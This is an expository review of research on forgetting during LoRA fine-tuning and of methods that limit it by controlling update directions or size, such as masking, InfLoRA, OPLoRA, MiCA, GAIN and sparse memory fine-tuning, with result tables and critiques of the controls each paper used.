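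When Marchetta and colleagues switched tasks before the units had specialised, LoRA raised the old task's error much less than full fine-tuning did. It learned the new task more slowly at first but reached a similar final error. When they switched after specialisation, LoRA forgot as much as full fine-tuning when compared at the same error on the new task, because both methods rewrote the units that had specialised to old features.

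Pretrained language models have trained for a long time and contain quite specific features, so they may be closer to the specialised case. Marchetta and colleagues think the unspecialised case is also realistic, since people usually stop training once performance is good enough. But their specialised result may depend on the set-up. They started the new head with all its weight on the half of the units that had learned the old task, which encourages both methods to reuse those units. Their adapters also started with A at zero and B nonzero, the reverse of the usual arrangement, which they expect to cause more forgetting.

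Before specialisation, and with c = 0.5, learning of the new task improved as the rank rose from 1 to about 5, the number of features in that task. Between there and rank 10, learning stopped improving but forgetting kept increasing.

Forgetting was greatest when the tasks were moderately similar. Tasks with nearly perpendicular features barely interact, and nearly identical tasks can share the same features, but training on a moderately similar task distorts the old features. After specialisation, however, forgetting fell steadily as the tasks became more similar.

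### Protecting the units the old task uses

Marchetta and colleagues then controlled the direction of the update. They ranked the student's hidden units by the size of their weights in the old head and froze the top five. In LoRA, they did this by fixing B to a matrix of zeros and ones that restricts the update to the other five units, and training A and the new head. For the same improvement on the new task, this masked version caused much less forgetting than ordinary LoRA, both before and after specialisation.

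Fixing B also restricts training, which might reduce forgetting whichever units are frozen. As controls, the researchers froze the five least important units, or five random ones, at the same rank. All versions performed comparably on the new task. Full fine-tuning forgot the most, followed by LoRA with the least important units frozen, ordinary LoRA, LoRA with random units frozen, and LoRA with the most important units frozen. Freezing the least important units was worse than freezing none because it concentrated the whole update on the important ones. Freezing random units still helped, perhaps because it protects about half of the important units by chance.

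Protecting units can also prevent a model from fully learning the new task. After specialisation, the masked student could learn the new task fully only if both the rank and the number of free units were at least five. With eight of the ten units frozen, it could not do so at any rank.

The methods came in a similar order on real images. In one test, a two-layer network learned to separate handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, then even digits from odd ones. In another, ResNet-18, a standard image network, learned to recognise 50 of the CIFAR-100 dataset's classes and then five further groups of 10. Here the mask protected output channels instead of hidden units. The researchers estimated each channel's importance from its effect on the old task's loss, and protected half of the channels after the first task and a few more after each later one. The table gives results with rank-8 adapters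 at each method's best learning rate.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning a task | Later change in accuracy | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.1% | −15.9 points | 74.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, masked | 84.9% | −7.2 points | 78.3% |
| LoRA | 85.9% | −11.9 points | 75.2% |
| LoRA, masked | 84.3% | −6.1 points | 78.7% |

The mask had a larger effect than low rank, and with it the two methods reached about the same accuracy. With ordinary LoRA, about half of the update fell on the more important half of the channels at every rank, as it would if the update ignored importance. This is the most direct evidence that lowering the rank does not steer an update away from old features.

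### From ten hidden units to a language model

Marchetta and colleagues warn against applying the theory's quantitative predictions to large networks. A rank of five is half the maximum for a layer with ten hidden units, whereas a rank of eight is only 0.2% of the maximum for a matrix of width 4096. The number of features in the small model's new task is also known. Nobody knows that number for a task such as medical question answering, so users cannot work out from the theory how high to set the rank.

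The student is also given the identity of each task and has a separate head for each, while a language model uses one output layer for all tasks. Half of the student's units are spare, but a heavily pretrained language model may have little capacity left. A mask also protects less in a deep network. In ResNet-18, the representation of the first task still drifted, probably because earlier layers changed the frozen channels' inputs.

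The mechanism should carry over to language models, because the form of the update makes interference depend on both the read and write directions. How much a user can gain by controlling those directions in a language model is an empirical question. Controlling them is also harder there, because the old tasks are everything the model learned in pretraining, and developers rarely have the pretraining data to identify the directions it uses. Several methods use a substitute for that data.

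### Restricting what the adapter reads

For a sequence of new tasks, a developer can record which input directions each task uses. Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, do this for vision transformers. They add a new adapter for each task, choose its read directions before training, and then train only the write directions. To choose them, they collect the new task's inputs to the layer as the columns of a matrix H and remove everything that lies in the stored directions M of earlier tasks:

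H − MMᵀH

The read directions are the r strongest directions left in the new inputs after removing their stored part. In the two-dimensional example, the stored direction is (1, 0) and the new input is (1, 1). Removing the stored part leaves (0, 1), which is the harmless read direction in the table. If an old input lies entirely in the stored directions, the adapter reads nothing from it, so the layer's output for that input stays the same.

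The method needs no old examples, only the stored directions, which it updates after each task. Nothing is stored before the first task, so the first adapter reads along the strongest directions of its own inputs, whether or not pretraining also used them. Liang and Li report better results than earlier methods for learning tasks in sequence. Those gains are on the new tasks, so they do not show that the method would protect what a model learned in pretraining.

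### Using the singular vectors of the weights

The pretrained weights are always available. Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, assume that the most important old knowledge lies in the leading singular directions of W0. If U holds the k leading output directions and V the k leading input directions, their update is

(I − UUᵀ)BA(I − VVᵀ)

The factor on the right removes the leading input directions from the adapter's input, and the factor on the left removes the leading output directions from its output. For a leading pair with input direction v, output direction u and singular value σ, the update maps v to zero, so the fine-tuned matrix still maps v to σu. Xiong and Xie prove that the fine-tuned matrix keeps all k leading pairs and their singular values exactly.

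This guarantee covers only inputs that lie entirely in the leading directions. Real inputs also have components in other directions, and the adapter can still act on those. The preserved pairs also may not remain the strongest ones. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, artificial updates along leading pretrained directions never produced an intruder dimension. OPLoRA rules out exactly those updates, so a strong enough OPLoRA update could still produce an intruder dimension.

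Xiong and Xie fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on common sense, mathematics and code, and tested each model on three benchmarks from other areas. Protecting 128 directions raised the average score on these benchmarks by 0.4 to 2.0 points over LoRA. When LLaMA-2 was fine-tuned on common sense, protecting 16 directions gave exactly the same three scores as LoRA. The paper gives no scores for the original models, so we cannot tell how much of the forgetting the method prevented. All methods used the same learning rate for each kind of training data, and LoRA might have matched these small gains at a lower rate.

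The same experiments include PiSSA, which starts its adapter in the leading directions. After LLaMA-2 was trained on mathematics, the PiSSA model solved more school mathematics problems than the LoRA model (48.1% against 44.9%) but answered fewer hard science questions correctly (36.4% against 41.4%). This fits the view that the leading directions hold old knowledge, although the two updates may also have differed in size.

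Limiting the size of an update can protect old abilities without any choice of direction, as capping update strength also did. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, penalise the size of LoRA's update, most heavily in the lower layers. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on common-sense questions and tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. The original model scored 29.8%, ordinary LoRA 23.1% and the penalised version 28.3%. The penalised version also did better than ordinary LoRA on one of the training tasks. MMLU questions have four options, so ordinary LoRA's score is below chance, and part of its drop may come from the form of its answers. To show that direction matters in a language model, a method has to outperform a LoRA update that is simply smaller.

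Rüdiger and Raschka (2026), in *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, come closer to isolating the effect of direction. Their method fixes B to the r output directions of W0 with the smallest singular values and trains only A, starting from zero. The adapter can therefore add to the output only in the directions where the pretrained matrix contributes least. They tuned the rank, learning rate and number of epochs separately for their method and for LoRA, which few comparisons of this kind do.

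On 300 questions about blog posts published after the models' training data ended, Llama-2-7B scored 61.3% with MiCA and 58.3% with LoRA, against 56.2% for the original chat model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 75.6%, 73.9% and 72.9%. After training on a German history book, Llama-2 answered 40 of 102 questions correctly with MiCA and about 30 with LoRA, up from 28 for the original model. Rüdiger and Raschka describe this as up to 5.9 times as much new knowledge, because MiCA added 12 correct answers and LoRA added about 2.

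They also trained Qwen with B fixed to different directions, keeping everything else the same. The smallest singular directions gave 75.6%, the largest 74.2% and random ones 73.8%. If new knowledge fits best where the old matrix is weakest, we would expect random directions to beat the largest ones, but they did not. All runs also used the settings that suited the smallest directions.

These experiments provide little evidence about forgetting. HellaSwag scores stayed within about one point of the original model's under both MiCA and LoRA, so there was little forgetting to prevent, and the comparison of directions measured only new knowledge.

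### Rescaling the directions already in use

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* that forgetting depends only on whether the outputs of the fine-tuned matrix stay in the space that W0's outputs span. Their method, GAIN, multiplies each number entering an attention output matrix by a trainable factor that starts at 1. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, does the same for each hidden unit in the feed-forward blocks. The matrix becomes W0S, where S is diagonal, so its outputs are still combinations of W0's columns. GAIN needs no old data because it can only strengthen or weaken what the matrix already does.

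This property usually cannot explain why LoRA behaves differently. The matrices that GAIN rescales typically have at least as many columns as rows, so their outputs normally span the whole output space, which no update can leave. Forgetting can also happen within that space. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, GAIN-FFN at a high learning rate raised perplexity on previously learned kinds of text to 13.5% above the original model's.

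At ordinary learning rates, GAIN-FFN retained more than LoRA. Yao and colleagues trained five models of 774 million to 70 billion parameters on eight kinds of text in turn. At the end, perplexity on the earlier kinds of text was 7–13% below the original model's with GAIN-FFN, and 18–36% above it with rank-one LoRA. But the learning rate was too high for LoRA in some of the models. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on medical abstracts alone with LoRA at this rate made its predictions of those abstracts 8.3% worse. At a lower rate, LoRA improved them by 4.1%, compared with 1.3% for GAIN, and neither method damaged predictions on unrelated text.

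The fairest comparison over the full sequence used GPT-2 Large, with a lower learning rate and longer training for LoRA. Both methods improved performance on each new kind of text by about 18% when they trained on it. Compared with the original model, performance on the earlier kinds was still 12.9% better with GAIN-FFN but 7.2% worse with LoRA. LoRA's rank made little difference in a separate set of runs, where performance on the earlier kinds was 12.2% worse at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16.

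Yao and colleagues also compared the ten leading directions of the matrices before and after the training sequence. The overlap was 0.91 for GAIN-FFN and 0.53 for LoRA. Their theory implies an overlap of exactly 1 for GAIN, but rescaling can also rotate singular vectors. The gap between the methods suggests a difference in orientation, though the updates may also have differed in size. An update can also add new directions without causing forgetting. With an EWC penalty on changes to important weights, LoRA could leave the model 11.7% better on the earlier kinds of text than it was originally, but it learned each new kind less well than GAIN-FFN did.

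### Updating only a few memory entries

Sparse memory fine-tuning explicitly separates the inputs an update can affect from those it can't. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added a table of 16,384 value vectors to each of three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each token, the layer compares a query with a set of keys, retrieves a few of the values and adds their weighted sum to the feed-forward output. Changing a value therefore has no effect at that layer on inputs that do not retrieve it.

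The keys stay frozen during training on the new task, and each step changes at most 512 values per layer. To choose them, Gupta and colleagues compare how often the current batch retrieves each value with how often ordinary text does. One of their two scoring rules is

score = p × ln(p/q)

where p is the value's share of all retrievals in the batch and q is its share in background text. A value that accounts for 2% of retrievals in the batch and 0.1% in the background scores 0.06. One that accounts for 5% of both scores zero, so the method tends to leave it alone. The background text is 2,000 examples from a public collection of assistant conversations, which stand in for the pretraining data.

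The researchers trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions and tested it on encyclopedic text and general-knowledge questions. The table shows the results with this scoring rule.

| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity, encyclopedic text | General-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory, trainable scale | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
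| LoRA, rank 16 | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

The sparse memory forgot almost nothing but learned only about half as much as LoRA. When a trainable factor scaled the memory's contribution, it learned more but also lost more general knowledge. The comparison used only one rank and learning rate for LoRA, so a LoRA run with a lower rank or learning rate might have reached a similar balance between learning and forgetting.

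Before the medical training, the researchers trained the memory on 50,000 assistant replies. This may explain why perplexity on encyclopedic text ended slightly below the original model's, but they did not separate the effect of this earlier training from the effect of the sparse updates. They also did not report a version that updated 512 values chosen at random from those the batch retrieved. That control would show whether the method works because it avoids values that ordinary text uses or because it changes so few values at each step.
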